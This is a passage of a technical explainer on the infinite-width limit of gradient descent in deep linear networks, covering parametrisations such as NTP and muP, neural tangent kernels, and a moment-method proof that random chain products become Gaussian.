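# Infinite-width limits of gradient descent in deep linear networks

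## Linear networks, gradient descent and random initial weights

A deep linear network is a neural network without the nonlinear steps. An ordinary network repeatedly multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of adjustable weights, then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each result, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. A deep linear network only does the matrix multiplications, so it computes a linear function of its input however many matrices it has. Training is still nonlinear because gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts all the matrices at once and the output depends on their product.

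The width m of a network is the number of neurons in each hidden layer, meaning each layer between input and output. Theorists study training as m grows without bound because very large random systems often behave more simply than medium-sized ones. *Infinite-Width Limit of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Chizat, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) derives this limit for linear networks with three weight matrices. If the initial weights and learning rates scale suitably with width, the function the network computes follows a fixed path in the limit, even though the initial weights are random. Gradient descent on an infinitely wide linear network with a particular non-random initialization follows the same path. In the randomly initialized network, the individual weights remain random, and the paper derives their distribution.

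### The network and its predictor

The input x is a list of d numbers. The first weight matrix, U, has m rows and d columns and turns x into m numbers, the first hidden layer. The middle matrix W is m by m and produces the second hidden layer. The last layer V is a vector of m weights that combines these into a single output:

$$h(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}V_i\sum_{j=1}^{m}W_{ij}\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}U_{j\ell}\,x_\ell = V^\top W U x .$$

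Multiplying the three matrices together before applying them to x gives a single vector λ with d entries, the linear predictor:

$$h(x)=\lambda\cdot x,\qquad \lambda=U^\top W^\top V,\qquad \lambda_\ell=\sum_{i,j}V_iW_{ij}U_{j\ell}.$$

With d = 10 and m = 1,000 the network has 1,011,000 weights, but its output depends on them only through the ten entries of λ. Many different settings of the weights therefore compute the same function. For example, doubling U and halving V leaves the function unchanged, as does replacing U by PU and W by WP⁻¹ for any invertible m by m matrix P.

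### Why training is nonlinear: two weights

The smallest example already shows why this redundancy matters. Take a single input number x and two weights, so that the output is v·u·x. Suppose that x² averages to one over the data and that the right slope is σ. Up to a constant, the average squared error is then ½(σ − uv)². Gradient descent moves each weight a small amount, set by the step size τ, in the direction that lowers the error fastest. Writing r = σ − uv for the remaining error, one step is

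$$u\leftarrow u+\tau\,v\,r,\qquad v\leftarrow v+\tau\,u\,r .$$

A model with a single weight θ and output θx would follow θ ← θ + τ(σ − θ). This is a linear rule, under which the remaining error shrinks by the same factor 1 − τ at every step. Multiplying out the two-weight update gives something else for the slope p = uv:

$$p\leftarrow p+\tau\,r\,(u^2+v^2)+\tau^2r^2\,p .$$

The speed now depends on u² + v², which the slope alone does not determine, so two networks that compute the same function can compute different functions after one step. For example, let σ = 1 and τ = 0.1, and start one network at u = v = 0.1 and another at u = 1, v = 0.01. Both compute 0.01x, but after one step the first has slope 0.012 and the second 0.109.

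Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set the same pair of models side by side in continuous time. From small equal weights the slope follows an S-shaped curve,

$$\frac{p(t)}{\sigma}=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{\sigma}{p(0)}-1\right)e^{-2\sigma t}},$$

while the one-weight model starting from zero follows 1 − e^(−t) and learns fastest at the very beginning. With σ = 1, the one-weight model gets halfway at t ≈ 0.69. The two-weight network needs t ≈ 2.3 if its slope starts at 0.01, and t ≈ 4.6 if it starts at 0.0001. Each weight scales the other's rate of change, so when both are small neither can move much. At u = v = 0 nothing moves at all, although the error there is large. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, classify this point as a saddle: the error falls in some directions away from it and rises in others.

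### The loss, the vector ξ and the update

For the full network, let L(ŷ, y) be a smooth loss that measures how bad the prediction ŷ is when the true answer is y. The usual choice is the square loss ½(ŷ − y)². Training tries to lower the average of L(h(x), y) over a data distribution ρ, which may simply be a finite list of examples with equal weight. The derivative of this average with respect to λ is

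$$\xi=\int L'(h(x),y)\;x\;d\rho(x,y),$$

where L′ is the derivative of the loss in its first argument. In words, ξ averages the inputs, each multiplied by how strongly the loss wants its prediction lowered. For the square loss it is the average of (λ·x − y)x, and it vanishes exactly when λ is a least-squares solution.

The chain rule then gives the gradient for each layer. With κ counting the steps, and every quantity on the right taken at step κ, gradient descent is

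$$\begin{aligned}
U(\kappa+1)&=U-\tau\,(W^\top V)\,\xi^\top,\\
W(\kappa+1)&=W-\tau\,V\,(U\xi)^\top,\\
V(\kappa+1)&=V-\tau\,W U\,\xi .
\end{aligned}$$

The data enter only through the d numbers in ξ. The update to the middle matrix W is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. After κ steps, W therefore differs from its initial value by a matrix of rank at most κ, at any width. This hints that the limit might be tractable. In practice, each layer also has its own learning rate, with a factor that depends on m.

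Full-batch gradient descent uses the same ρ at every step. Mini-batch training, also called stochastic gradient descent, replaces ρ at step κ with a distribution ρ_κ over a small sample of examples. Chizat and colleagues cover both by letting ρ_κ change from step to step, requiring only that the average squared length of the inputs stay below the same bound at every step.

Gradient flow is the idealisation of gradient descent in which the step size goes to zero. It is the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇F(θ), where θ is the vector of all weights and F is the average loss. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), an introduction to that field and its links to deep learning, presents gradient descent as the Euler discretisation of this equation, the simplest way of solving it numerically, so κ steps of size τ approximate the flow at time t = κτ. The flow is easier to analyse, but a computer can only run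 the steps. In the scalar example, gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant, whereas one step of gradient descent multiplies it by 1 − τ²r², a loss of about one per cent for the numbers above. Wendin and Altafini point out that the corresponding conservation laws for full matrices also do not hold exactly when the step size is finite.

### Why study networks that can only be linear

Deep linear networks are useful as test cases rather than for prediction, since ordinary least squares finds the same function directly. Like practical networks, they have a non-convex loss, far more weights than the task requires, and nonlinear training dynamics, but one can often calculate their behavior. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare solvable settings of this kind to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom in physics. Nam and colleagues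 argue that researchers should exhaust layered linear models before giving nonlinear activations the main role in any explanation, though some of the derivations behind this position are informal. Wendin and Altafini note that with nonlinear activations, the gradient depends on the state of the hidden neurons for each batch of inputs and loses its compact form. Results about linear networks are therefore only a guide to what to look for in the nonlinear case.

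In the scalar example, the slope after one step and the loss are both polynomials in τ. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) builds on the same observation for deep linear networks. It writes the training loss as a polynomial in the learning rate, then uses the infinite-width limit to prove that the best learning rate converges as width grows. Practitioners care about this because they want to tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, recover the same kind of transfer from a theory of wide linear networks trained on large amounts of random data.

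According to Simon and colleagues, exact solutions for linear networks typically assume gradient flow, simplified data and carefully chosen initial weights. Real training, however, starts from random weights.

### Random initial weights

Some randomness in the initial weights is hard to avoid. If all weights are zero, every gradient is zero and the weights never change. If all the weights within each layer are equal, every neuron in a layer receives the same update, so the neurons stay identical and the layer can represent no more than a single neuron could. The standard approach is to draw each weight independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and a variance that depends on m.

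Two facts from probability make the result manageable when m is large. The law of large numbers is that the average of many independent terms with the same distribution settles on its expected value. Suppose the entries of U are independent Gaussians with variance one. Each neuron in the first hidden layer then takes a random value with variance |x|², and the average of the squared values over the m neurons,

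$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m (Ux)_j^2,$$

approaches |x|². The central limit theorem describes what is left over: multiplied by √m, the gap between the average and its expected value has a distribution that approaches a Gaussian. In this example the standard deviation of the average is |x|²√(2/m), about 14 per cent of |x|² for 100 neurons and 1.4 per cent for 10,000.

The central limit theorem also constrains the size of the weights. A neuron in the second hidden layer adds up m independent terms W_ij(Ux)_j with random signs, and the sum has size √m times the size of one term. The entries of W must therefore have size about 1/√m to keep the sum from blowing up or vanishing as the width grows. The right size for V is less obvious. The neural tangent parametrisation (NTP) and the maximal update parametrisation (μP) are two standard choices, with V smaller in μP, and they lead to different limits.

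Both facts apply only at step zero. After one update, every row of U contains the same ξ, which depends on all the weights in the network, so the terms are no longer independent. For networks with one hidden layer, the conclusions still hold after training begins. *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) proves a law of large numbers in which the trained network converges in probability to a deterministic model. In *Quantifying Uncertainty In Wide Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Descours, Guillin and colleagues (2026) start from a central limit theorem that covers all of training. They show that the output at a given input is its limiting value plus a Gaussian fluctuation of order 1/√m, and derive a formula for its variance. They assume smooth, bounded activations, which excludes linear networks.

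### What "deterministic" can mean

The claim that a wide network "becomes deterministic" is ambiguous, and with three weight matrices it is true of some quantities but not others.

At each fixed step κ, the predictor λ converges with probability one to a fixed vector as m grows. If the same wide network is trained twice with different random initial weights but the same mini-batches in the same order, the two runs will therefore have nearly the same function at step 20. In the setting of Chizat and colleagues, the sequence ρ_κ is given in advance, so increasing the width removes the randomness due to the initial weights but not the randomness due to the batches. Descours and colleagues treat a different regime, in which the learning rate shrinks like 1/m and the number of steps grows with m, so the sampling noise of the data also averages out.

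Averages over a hidden layer, such as the mean square of the last-layer weights rescaled to order one, also become deterministic.

Individual weights, such as V₁ after twenty steps, differ from seed to seed at every width. As the width grows, however, the probability distribution of each weight converges, as does the joint distribution of any finite set of weights that stays fixed. This is the sense of convergence in distribution here, and it does not cover all m² entries of W together or the largest of them.

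With one hidden layer, the randomness of individual weights causes little difficulty, because the output depends only on the distribution of weights across neurons, which evolves deterministically. With two hidden layers, each pair of neurons in adjacent hidden layers has its own random weight. Chizat and colleagues found no natural rescaling under which all three layers of weights stay both non-trivial and deterministic, so their description of the limit has to include some randomness.

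### Three questions

As width grows, the predictor converges to a fixed path, but the scalar example shows that the next λ cannot be computed from the current λ and the data alone. The limit therefore has to keep track of more numbers from one step to the next, and nothing guarantees in advance that they follow the gradient of any loss. For nonlinear networks, Greg Yang and Edward Hu had already characterised the limit by an abstract algorithm, which Chizat and colleagues describe as more complex than the finite network it came from and hard to study beyond a few steps.

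The weights start as independent Gaussians. After one step of gradient descent, U contains a multiple of WᵀV, and the next forward pass multiplies U by W, which produces the term WWᵀV. Because W occurs twice, the central limit theorem for independent terms does not cover the sums in this product.

If the predictor's error scales like that of an ordinary average, it will be of order 1/√m, so one more correct digit requires a hundred times the width. Training could make the error larger, since each step starts from the errors of the one before. For networks with one hidden layer, Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Dynamical Central Limit Theorem for Shallow Neural Networks* that the fluctuations, multiplied by √m, stay bounded in mean square throughout training and eventually vanish if the limiting dynamics fits the training data exactly. Their proof does not automatically extend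 to a network with a random matrix in the middle.

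## How weight sizes and learning rates decide which limit appears

A parametrisation sets the initial weight size and learning rate of each layer as functions of the width m. For example, the last-layer weights V could start at size 1/√m or 1/m. Different parametrisations produce different networks as m goes to infinity, so a theorem about the infinite-width limit is incomplete unless the parametrisation is specified.

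The same scaling rule can be written in different ways. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) describes each layer by a fixed prefactor m^(−a), trainable weights with initial standard deviation m^(−b), and a learning rate proportional to m^(−c). One of the three exponents is redundant. The effective weight, which is the prefactor times the trainable weight, starts at size m^(−a−b). The prefactor scales both the gradient and the resulting update, so the effective learning rate is proportional to m^(−2a−c). The table lists only these effective sizes and rates.

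| | μP | NTP | Integrable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial entries of U | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Initial entries of W | 1/√m | 1/√m | 1/m |
| Initial entries of V | 1/m | 1/√m | 1/m |
| Learning rate for U | τm | τ | τm |
| Learning rate for W | τ | τ/m | τ |
| Learning rate for V | τ/m | τ/m | τ/m |

The μP column is the setting of Chizat and colleagues. The integrable scaling has the same learning rates as μP, but its middle matrix starts √m times smaller. Its name comes from *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (Hajjar, Chizat and Giraud, 2021). "Integrable" refers to sums of m terms of size 1/m, which stay finite even if every term has the same sign.

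### One gradient step

Let η_U, η_W and η_V be the three learning rates. Substituting the update rules into λ = UᵀWᵀV and keeping the terms of first order in the rates gives

$$\lambda(1)\approx\lambda(0)-\Big[\eta_U\,|W^\top V|^2\,I_d+\eta_W\,|V|^2\,U^\top U+\eta_V\,U^\top W^\top W U\Big]\,\xi .$$

Each term in the bracket is one layer's contribution, and the law of large numbers gives its size. The columns of U are nearly orthogonal, and each has m entries with mean square one, so UᵀU ≈ m I_d. The squared length of V is about 1 under NTP and about 1/m under the other two scalings. Multiplying an independent vector by W or Wᵀ roughly preserves its length when the entries of W have size 1/√m, and divides it by about √m when they have size 1/m.

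Under μP, U therefore contributes τm · (1/m), W contributes τ · (1/m) · m, and V contributes (τ/m) · m. All three equal τ, which is why the rates contain those factors of m. The next table repeats the calculation for the other scalings. It also gives the length of each layer's update divided by the length of its initial weights, up to factors that do not depend on m.

| | μP | NTP | Integrable |
|---|---|---|---|
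| Size of initial predictor | 1/√m | 1 | 1/m |
| Relative change in U | 1 | 1/√m | 1/√m |
| Relative change in W | 1/√m | 1/m | 1 |
| Relative change in V | 1 | 1/√m | 1/√m |
| Output change due to U | −τξ | −τξ | −τξ/m |
| Output change due to W | −τξ | −τξ | −τξ |
| Output change due to V | −τξ | −τξ | −τξ/m |

The predictor's first move is −3τξ under both μP and NTP. The two parametrizations differ in where the predictor starts and how far the weights move to produce that change.

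Under μP with m = 10,000, the middle matrix's entries start at about 0.01 and change by an amount on the order of 0.0001, yet the matrix contributes as much as the other layers because its update has rank one. All 100 million small changes line up with V on one side and Uξ on the other, so their effects add, while the initial entries have random signs and their effects mostly cancel.

Entries from different columns of the first table cannot be combined freely. If V has size 1/√m, as in NTP, but W is trained at the μP rate τ, the middle layer's contribution is τ · 1 · m, which grows in proportion to the width. Yang and Hu use this example to explain a familiar problem with the default initialisation in PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library. The default has V at size 1/√m and one learning rate for all layers, so the rate has to shrink like 1/m to keep the output finite. On CIFAR-10,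 a standard small-image dataset, Yang and Hu found that the largest usable rate fell like 1/m under the default and stayed constant under μP.

### Under NTP the network becomes linear regression

The bracket in the formula above is a small instance of the neural tangent kernel. For any network, this kernel takes two inputs x and x′, computes the derivative of each output with respect to every weight, and sums the products of the two derivatives. With NTP's learning rates as weights in the sum, the three-matrix linear network has

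$$K(x,x')=|W^\top V|^2\,x\cdot x'+|V|^2\,\frac{(Ux)\cdot(Ux')}{m}+\frac{(WUx)\cdot(WUx')}{m}\;\longrightarrow\;3\,x\cdot x' .$$

The kernel K determines how a gradient step on one example changes the output on another. Under NTP, each layer changes by at most a fraction of order 1/√m in any fixed number of steps, so in the infinite-width limit K is still 3x·x′ at step 20. Every update of the infinitely wide network is then λ ← λ − 3τξ, which is ordinary gradient descent on a linear model with three times the step size.

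The starting point is unusual, though. Given U and W, the initial predictor is Gaussian with covariance close to the identity, so it does not vanish as m grows. For the square loss, let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over the data and λ* a least-squares solution. Then ξ = Σ(λ − λ*), and

$$\lambda(\kappa)=\lambda^*+(I_d-3\tau\Sigma)^\kappa\,(\lambda(0)-\lambda^*).$$

This is a fixed vector plus a fixed matrix times a Gaussian vector. At every step, the output at x is therefore Gaussian with variance |(I_d − 3τΣ)^κ x|², and outputs at several inputs are jointly Gaussian, which makes the network's function a Gaussian process. If the data cover all d directions and the step is small enough, the variance shrinks to zero as training continues. With five examples in ten dimensions, the gradient is always zero in at least five directions, so networks of any width trained from different seeds will give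 the same outputs on the data but different outputs on inputs outside its span.

Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced the neural tangent kernel in 2018 and showed that it converges to a fixed kernel for wide nonlinear networks. The next year, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that below a threshold learning rate, a wide network stays within order 1/√m of its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial weights. They also trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. The first and last layers changed by a fraction of order 1/√m and the middle layers by order 1/m, the same exponents as in the table.

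In general, the trained Gaussian process is not the Bayesian posterior of any model. Lee and colleagues note a possible exception when the covariance of the initial outputs is proportional to the kernel, as it is for linear networks without bias terms. Here the covariance is x·x′ and the kernel is 3x·x′. If a linear function fits the examples exactly, training the infinitely wide network to convergence is equivalent to drawing one sample from the posterior of Bayesian linear regression, with a standard Gaussian prior on λ and noise-free observations.

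Training is called lazy when the weights change so little, relative to their size, that the network behaves like its first-order expansion. This does not require a large width. For example, suppose the two-weight network of the previous section has target slope 1 and starts at u = 10, v = 0. Gradient flow conserves u² − v², so the network reaches uv = 1 at v ≈ 0.1 with u almost unchanged, and the speed u² + v² rises only from 100 to 100.02. If it starts at u = 1, v = 0 instead, the speed rises from 1 to 2.24. Simon and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a 200-neuron nonlinear network whose output is multiplied by a constant. When the constant is 30, the loss falls while the weights hardly move, but when it is 0.1, the weights grow and cluster around the directions that matter for the task. Under NTP, increasing the width has much the same effect as raising this constant.

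### A guarantee at finite width

The nearly frozen kernel also makes it possible to prove that training works at a finite width. Du and Hu (2019), in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, consider L weight matrices, Gaussian initial weights, d_out outputs and the square loss summed over the examples. For three matrices and one output, their scaling is exactly NTP. Let X be the matrix with the inputs as columns and r its rank. Let κ_X be the condition number of XᵀX, the ratio of its largest to its smallest nonzero eigenvalue. (Du and Hu write κ, which here already counts steps.) Finally, let Φ be the best linear map from inputs to targets, choosing the one with the smallest spectral norm if there are several. Their condition on the width is

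$$m\;\ge\;C\,L\,\max\Big\{r\,\kappa_X^3\,d_{\rm out}\,(1+\|\Phi\|^2),\;\; r\,\kappa_X^3\log\tfrac{r}{\delta},\;\;\log L\Big\},$$

where C is an unspecified constant and δ is the allowed probability of failure. If the learning rate is also at most d_out/(3L‖XᵀX‖), then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap between the loss and its minimum shrinks at least geometrically. The number of steps to reach accuracy ε is of order κ_X log(1/ε), the same as for linear regression. The factor L in the learning rate has the same origin as the 3 in the kernel, since each matrix contributes an equal share of the change.

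Ignoring logarithms and the size of Φ, the required width is of order L·r·d_out·κ_X³. For three matrices, ten input directions and one output, this product is 240 when κ_X = 2 and 30,000 when κ_X = 10, before multiplying by C.

The proof is an induction on three facts that support one another. While the loss falls geometrically, each layer's total movement stays below a bound that does not depend on the width m. The initial weight matrices grow in norm with m, so in a wide enough network this movement barely changes their products. As long as the singular values of those products stay near their initial values, the loss keeps falling geometrically.

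The theorem needs no assumption on the data. Before it, Ohad Shamir had shown in 2018 that gradient descent from a standard random initialisation can need a number of steps exponential in the depth when each layer has a single neuron. Du and Hu left open whether their width condition is tight. A follow-up, *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* (2020), partly answered this by showing that the width must grow in proportion to the depth for Gaussian weights but need not grow with depth for orthogonal initial matrices.

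So the theorem shows that training succeeds and how fast. It does not determine the path the predictor takes, because many sequences of predictors satisfy the same bound on the loss. The argument also does not carry over to μP, where U and V move by amounts comparable to their initial size no matter how large m is.

### The integrable scaling and its degenerate limit

Under the integrable scaling, only the middle matrix W contributes to the first step. The initial W acts like zero in the limit, because the entries of WU start at size 1/√m while the first update changes them by order one. When one of three factors in a product is zero, only the derivative with respect to that factor can be nonzero. The other two matrices therefore begin to change at the second step.

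With one input, U and V change only by multiples of their initial values, and W is a multiple of VUᵀ. The infinitely wide network then follows the path of three scalar weights that start at 1, 0 and 1, so it does no more than a network with one neuron per layer. Chizat and colleagues call this scaling degenerate, and in that sense it is, but a network with three matrices does train.

With four matrices, two middle matrices act like zeros, so every derivative vanishes and the network is at the same kind of saddle as the two-weight example at u = v = 0. Hajjar and colleagues prove that with four or more weight matrices, the output stays at zero at every step in the limit. Their conditions on the activation function hold for the identity, so the result covers linear networks.

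They also study ways to avoid this problem. One is to use much larger learning rates for the first step only. For four matrices and the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, this means multiplying the usual rates by m in the outer layers and by √m in the middle ones. Training then matches a version of μP in which the initial middle matrices are subtracted after the first update. Keeping the larger rates after the first step makes the activations blow up. Another option is to give the initial weights a nonzero mean, but then all the entries of a middle matrix change by the same amount. A third is to enlarge the bias terms, but this makes the updates depend only weakly on the input. The nonzero mean and the larger bias terms both hurt learning in their image-classification experiments.

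### Why μP keeps its nonlinearity

Whether the NTP or μP limit appears depends on how V combines with the second hidden layer WUx. At the start, the m products V_i(WUx)_i have random signs, so their sum has size √m times one product. After an update, the change in the hidden layer contains a multiple of V. The products of V with this term all have the same sign, so their sum has size m times one product, and it stays finite only if each product is of order 1/m. If V has entries of size 1/√m, as in NTP, each hidden neuron can move by only about 1/√m, which disappears in the limit. If V has entries of size 1/m, as in μP, the hidden neurons can move by order one, but the initial output, √m · (1/m), tends to zero.

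The effect on the dynamics appears at the second step. Take one input with x² averaging to one, and write s = τξ(0). After one μP update, m|V|² has grown from 1 to 1 + s², because the change in V is nearly orthogonal to V and of comparable length. |U|²/m has grown by the same amount. The contribution of W to the next move is therefore proportional to (1 + s²)², and a similar calculation gives 1 + 5s² for each of the outer layers. To first order in the step size, the coefficient that was 3 becomes

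$$3+12\,s^2+s^4 .$$

Under μP, with target slope 1 and τ = 0.2, the first step takes the predictor from 0 to 0.6 and the coefficient from 3 to 3.48. With target slope 3, the first step raises the coefficient to 7.45. Under NTP the coefficient stays at 3 throughout training for both targets. The NTP update is linear, so tripling the target triples the predictor at every step and leaves the relative speed of learning unchanged. Under μP, the larger target makes learning relatively faster.

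Yang and Hu proved that this split is general. They classified every scaling of the type they studied, after discarding those that blow up and those under which the function never changes. Each remaining scaling either changes the last hidden layer by an amount that does not vanish in the limit or reduces to gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. Under any scaling of the first kind, the initial output tends to zero. They named μP for its distinguishing property, that every layer changes as much as it can without a blow-up.

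The proof assumes a tanh activation or a smoothed ReLU, and Yang and Hu point out that the classification fails for linear networks. If only the middle matrix of the three-matrix network trains under μP, the hidden layer changes by order one, but the kernel stays constant because U and V are fixed. The training dynamics of a linear network are nonlinear only because several layers train together. Chizat and colleagues therefore avoid claiming feature learning in the full sense for their model, and say that its dynamics stay nonlinear in the weights.

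In 2019 it was still unclear which limit described real networks. Lee and colleagues reported that the linearised model closely matched practical architectures, including a wide residual network. Yang and Hu then compared the two limits on word embeddings and on learning to recognise characters from a few examples. The μP limit outperformed both the kernel limit and finite networks, and finite networks approached it as their width grew. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extended the classification to adaptive optimisers, which rescale each weight's update using its gradients. It also showed that, for these optimisers, pretraining still brings no benefit in the counterpart of the kernel regime.

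Simon and colleagues now consider it largely settled that infinitely wide networks can learn features and that μP is the scaling to use, partly because it lets practitioners reuse learning rates across widths. They still see uses for the kernel limit, since it accurately predicts the test error of linearised models and there is evidence that fine-tuning a language model takes place close to the linearised regime. They also caution that the case for μP is asymptotic, while practical models have widths far smaller than the number of training examples.

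## The random middle matrix and the Gaussian vectors it produces

Under μP, the initial middle matrix keeps acting on the other two layers throughout training, which makes the limit hard to describe. A network with only two weight matrices, U and V, has no middle matrix, and its limit can be described in a few lines.

From here on, V stands for m times the last-layer weights, so its entries, like those of U, start as independent standard Gaussians.

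### Two weight matrices

Without W the predictor is λ = UᵀV/m, and the μP learning rates give the update

$$U\leftarrow U-\tau\,V\xi^\top,\qquad V\leftarrow V-\tau\,U\xi .$$

Each column of the new U is the old column plus a multiple of V, and the new V is the old V plus a combination of the columns of U. So after any number of steps, both layers are combinations of the same d + 1 vectors, namely the d columns of U(0) and the vector V(0). Let H be the m by d + 1 matrix with these vectors as its columns, and write U = HA and V = HB, where A has d + 1 rows and d columns and B has d + 1 entries. Substituting into the update gives

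$$A\leftarrow A-\tau\,B\xi^\top,\qquad B\leftarrow B-\tau\,A\xi,\qquad \lambda=A^\top\Big(\frac{H^\top H}{m}\Big)B .$$

This is exact at every width. The width and the random seed enter only through HᵀH/m, a matrix with d + 1 rows and columns whose entries are averages of m products of Gaussians. By the law of large numbers, it tends to the identity, with errors of order 1/√m. In the limit, λ = AᵀB, which is the predictor of a two-matrix network with d + 1 hidden neurons. This network always starts with A(0) equal to the identity with a row of zeros below it, and B(0) equal to zero except for a one in its last entry. With ten inputs, the infinitely wide network trains exactly like the two-matrix network with 11 hidden neurons, and the 121 entries of A and B describe it completely.

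The same formulas give the distribution of the weights. At step κ, the d + 1 weights attached to a hidden neuron are a fixed linear function of that neuron's initial weights, and the function is the same for every neuron. The weights therefore stay Gaussian, and those of different neurons stay independent in the limit.

### What the third matrix adds

The middle matrix is initialized as W(0) = m^(−1/2) Z, where Z is an m by m matrix of independent standard Gaussians. Multiplying a vector by Z or Zᵀ produces a new vector, while multiplying it by one of the rank-one updates to W gives only a multiple of a vector already present. The first step introduces m^(−1/2) ZᵀV and m^(−1/2) ZU, the second introduces m^(−1) ZᵀZU and m^(−1) ZZᵀV, and so on.

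Z and its transpose always alternate, because the forward pass uses Z to go from the first hidden layer to the second and the backward pass uses Zᵀ to return. After κ steps, the weights involve products of 0 to κ factors applied to each of the d + 1 starting vectors, which makes (d + 1)(κ + 1) vectors in all. For ten inputs and 20 steps that is 231, and each further step adds d + 1 more.

The growth occurs because the entries of Z are independent. If the middle matrix started as a random orthogonal matrix Q instead, QᵀQU would equal U, and the products would only give the columns of U, QᵀV, V and QU, which are 22 vectors for ten inputs. Chizat and colleagues note that much of the literature on linear networks assumes "balanced" initial matrices, and that most of the terms in their own analysis would vanish under this assumption. Orthogonal initialisation satisfies it, but standard initialisation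 with independent entries does not.

The effect of reusing Z is visible with a single input, where U is one vector. Given U, the entries of m^(−1/2) ZU are independent Gaussians with variance |U|²/m ≈ 1. Multiplying this vector by m^(−1/2) times an independent matrix would again give entries with mean square one, but multiplying it by m^(−1/2) Zᵀ gives m^(−1) ZᵀZU, whose entries have mean square 2 + 1/m.

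### Sums over chains

To see where the extra one comes from, write out the product for one input:

$$\Big(\frac1m Z^\top Z\,U\Big)_i=\frac1m\sum_{i_1,i_2=1}^m Z_{i_2 i}\,Z_{i_2 i_1}\,U_{i_1}.$$

Each term corresponds to a walk from neuron i₁ in the first hidden layer to neuron i₂ in the second, then back to neuron i in the first. The term has one entry of Z as a factor for each crossing. In m of the m² terms, the walk returns to its starting neuron (i₁ = i), so both crossings use the same entry of Z. After division by m, these terms add up to U_i times the average of m squared Gaussians, which is close to U_i. In the other m² − m terms, the two entries of Z are independent. These terms have mean zero and variance one and are uncorrelated with each other, so their sum, after division by m, has variance 1 − 1/m. The product is therefore approximately U plus a new random vector of about the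 same size.

The same bookkeeping works for any number of factors. A chain of length k is a walk with k crossings between the two layers. It visits k + 1 neurons if it never returns to one, counting neuron 5 of the first layer and neuron 5 of the second as different. Chizat and colleagues define J_k as the part of the k-fold product that comes from chains with no repeated neuron:

$$J_{k,i}=\frac{1}{m^{k/2}}\sum_{\substack{\text{chains of length }k\text{ ending at }i\\ \text{with no repeated neuron}}}\Big(\prod_{\text{crossings}}Z\Big)\;U_{\text{start}} .$$

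The chains for J_k start in the first hidden layer, whose neurons index the rows of U. The vectors K_k are defined the same way with V in place of U, and their chains start in the second hidden layer. We have J_0 = U, K_0 = V, and J_1 = m^(−1/2) ZU because a chain with a single crossing has no repeats. With d inputs, each column of U gives one column of J_k, so J_k is an m × d matrix.

The variance of an entry of J_k is the number of allowed chains divided by m^k. For k = 4, this is m(m − 1)²(m − 2)/m⁴, or 0.96 at width 100. For k ≥ 2m, there are no allowed chains because there are only 2m neurons to visit, so J_k is zero. The statements below therefore hold for a fixed k as the width grows.

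### Why these vectors become independent Gaussians

The central theorem about this family is that as m grows, any fixed finite set of entries of the J_k and K_k converges in distribution to independent standard Gaussians. Chizat and colleagues prove it by the method of moments. A Gaussian distribution is determined by its moments, the averages of its powers, so it is enough to show that every moment of the entries tends to the Gaussian value. For a standard Gaussian the moment of order p is zero when p is odd, and when p is even it is

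$$(p-1)!!=(p-1)(p-3)\cdots 3\cdot 1,$$

which gives 1, 3, 15 and 105 for p = 2, 4, 6 and 8. This is also the number of ways to split p objects into pairs, and the proof arrives at the formula by counting pairs.

Expanding each factor as a sum over chains turns the average of a product of powers of entries, such as J₂,₁⁴ · K₃,₇², into a sum over graphs, each a union of chains. In this example, each graph has four chains of length 2 and two of length 3, so it has N = 14 edges counted with repetition, and the sum is multiplied by m^(−N/2).

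The entries of Z are independent with mean zero, so a term averages to zero unless each of its edges appears at least twice. At most N/2 of the edges are then distinct. The end points of the chains are fixed, and each distinct edge, followed backwards from them, leads to at most one new neuron. There are therefore at most N/2 neurons to choose and about m^(N/2) graphs, which is just enough to cancel the factor in front. Each group of graphs with fewer neurons than this maximum is smaller by a factor of at least m, and all these groups together contribute at most C/m, where C does not depend on the width.

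In the graphs that contribute in the limit, every edge appears exactly twice. Counting the edges at each neuron shows that the chains must come in identical pairs, and that different pairs share no neurons except at their end points. Each of these graphs contributes 1, because the average involves only squares of variables with variance one. The limit of each moment is therefore the number of ways to pair up the chains. Four chains that end at the same neuron can be paired in three ways, so the fourth moment tends to 3. An odd number of chains cannot be paired, so the odd moments tend to 0.

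Independence follows from the same count. Chains of different lengths are never identical, so J_1 and J_3 cannot be paired. Two columns of U can share a chain, but the term then contains the product of two independent entries of U, which has mean zero.

The fourth moment of an entry of J_1 can be calculated exactly by expanding the fourth power. In 3m(m − 1) of the terms, two different edges each appear twice, and each of these terms contributes 1. In another m terms, a single edge appears four times, and each contributes the fourth moment of an entry of Z times that of an entry of U, which is 3 · 3 = 9. Dividing the total by m² gives 3 + 6/m, or 3.06 at width 100. If the entries of Z were random signs, +1 or −1, their fourth moment would be 1, and the fourth moment of an entry of J_1 would be exactly 3.

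Z does not have to be Gaussian, because its higher moments matter only in the part of the sum that disappears. The theorem needs only independent entries with mean zero, variance one and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. This insensitivity to the exact distribution is called universality. U and V can be non-Gaussian as well. J_0 and K_0 are equal to U and V, so they keep their original distribution, but all the later vectors are still Gaussian in the limit. Chizat and colleagues checked this numerically by starting the network from uniformly distributed weights. After 20 steps the last-layer weights were visibly not Gaussian, but subtracting their component along K_0 left a Gaussian shape.

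### The recursion

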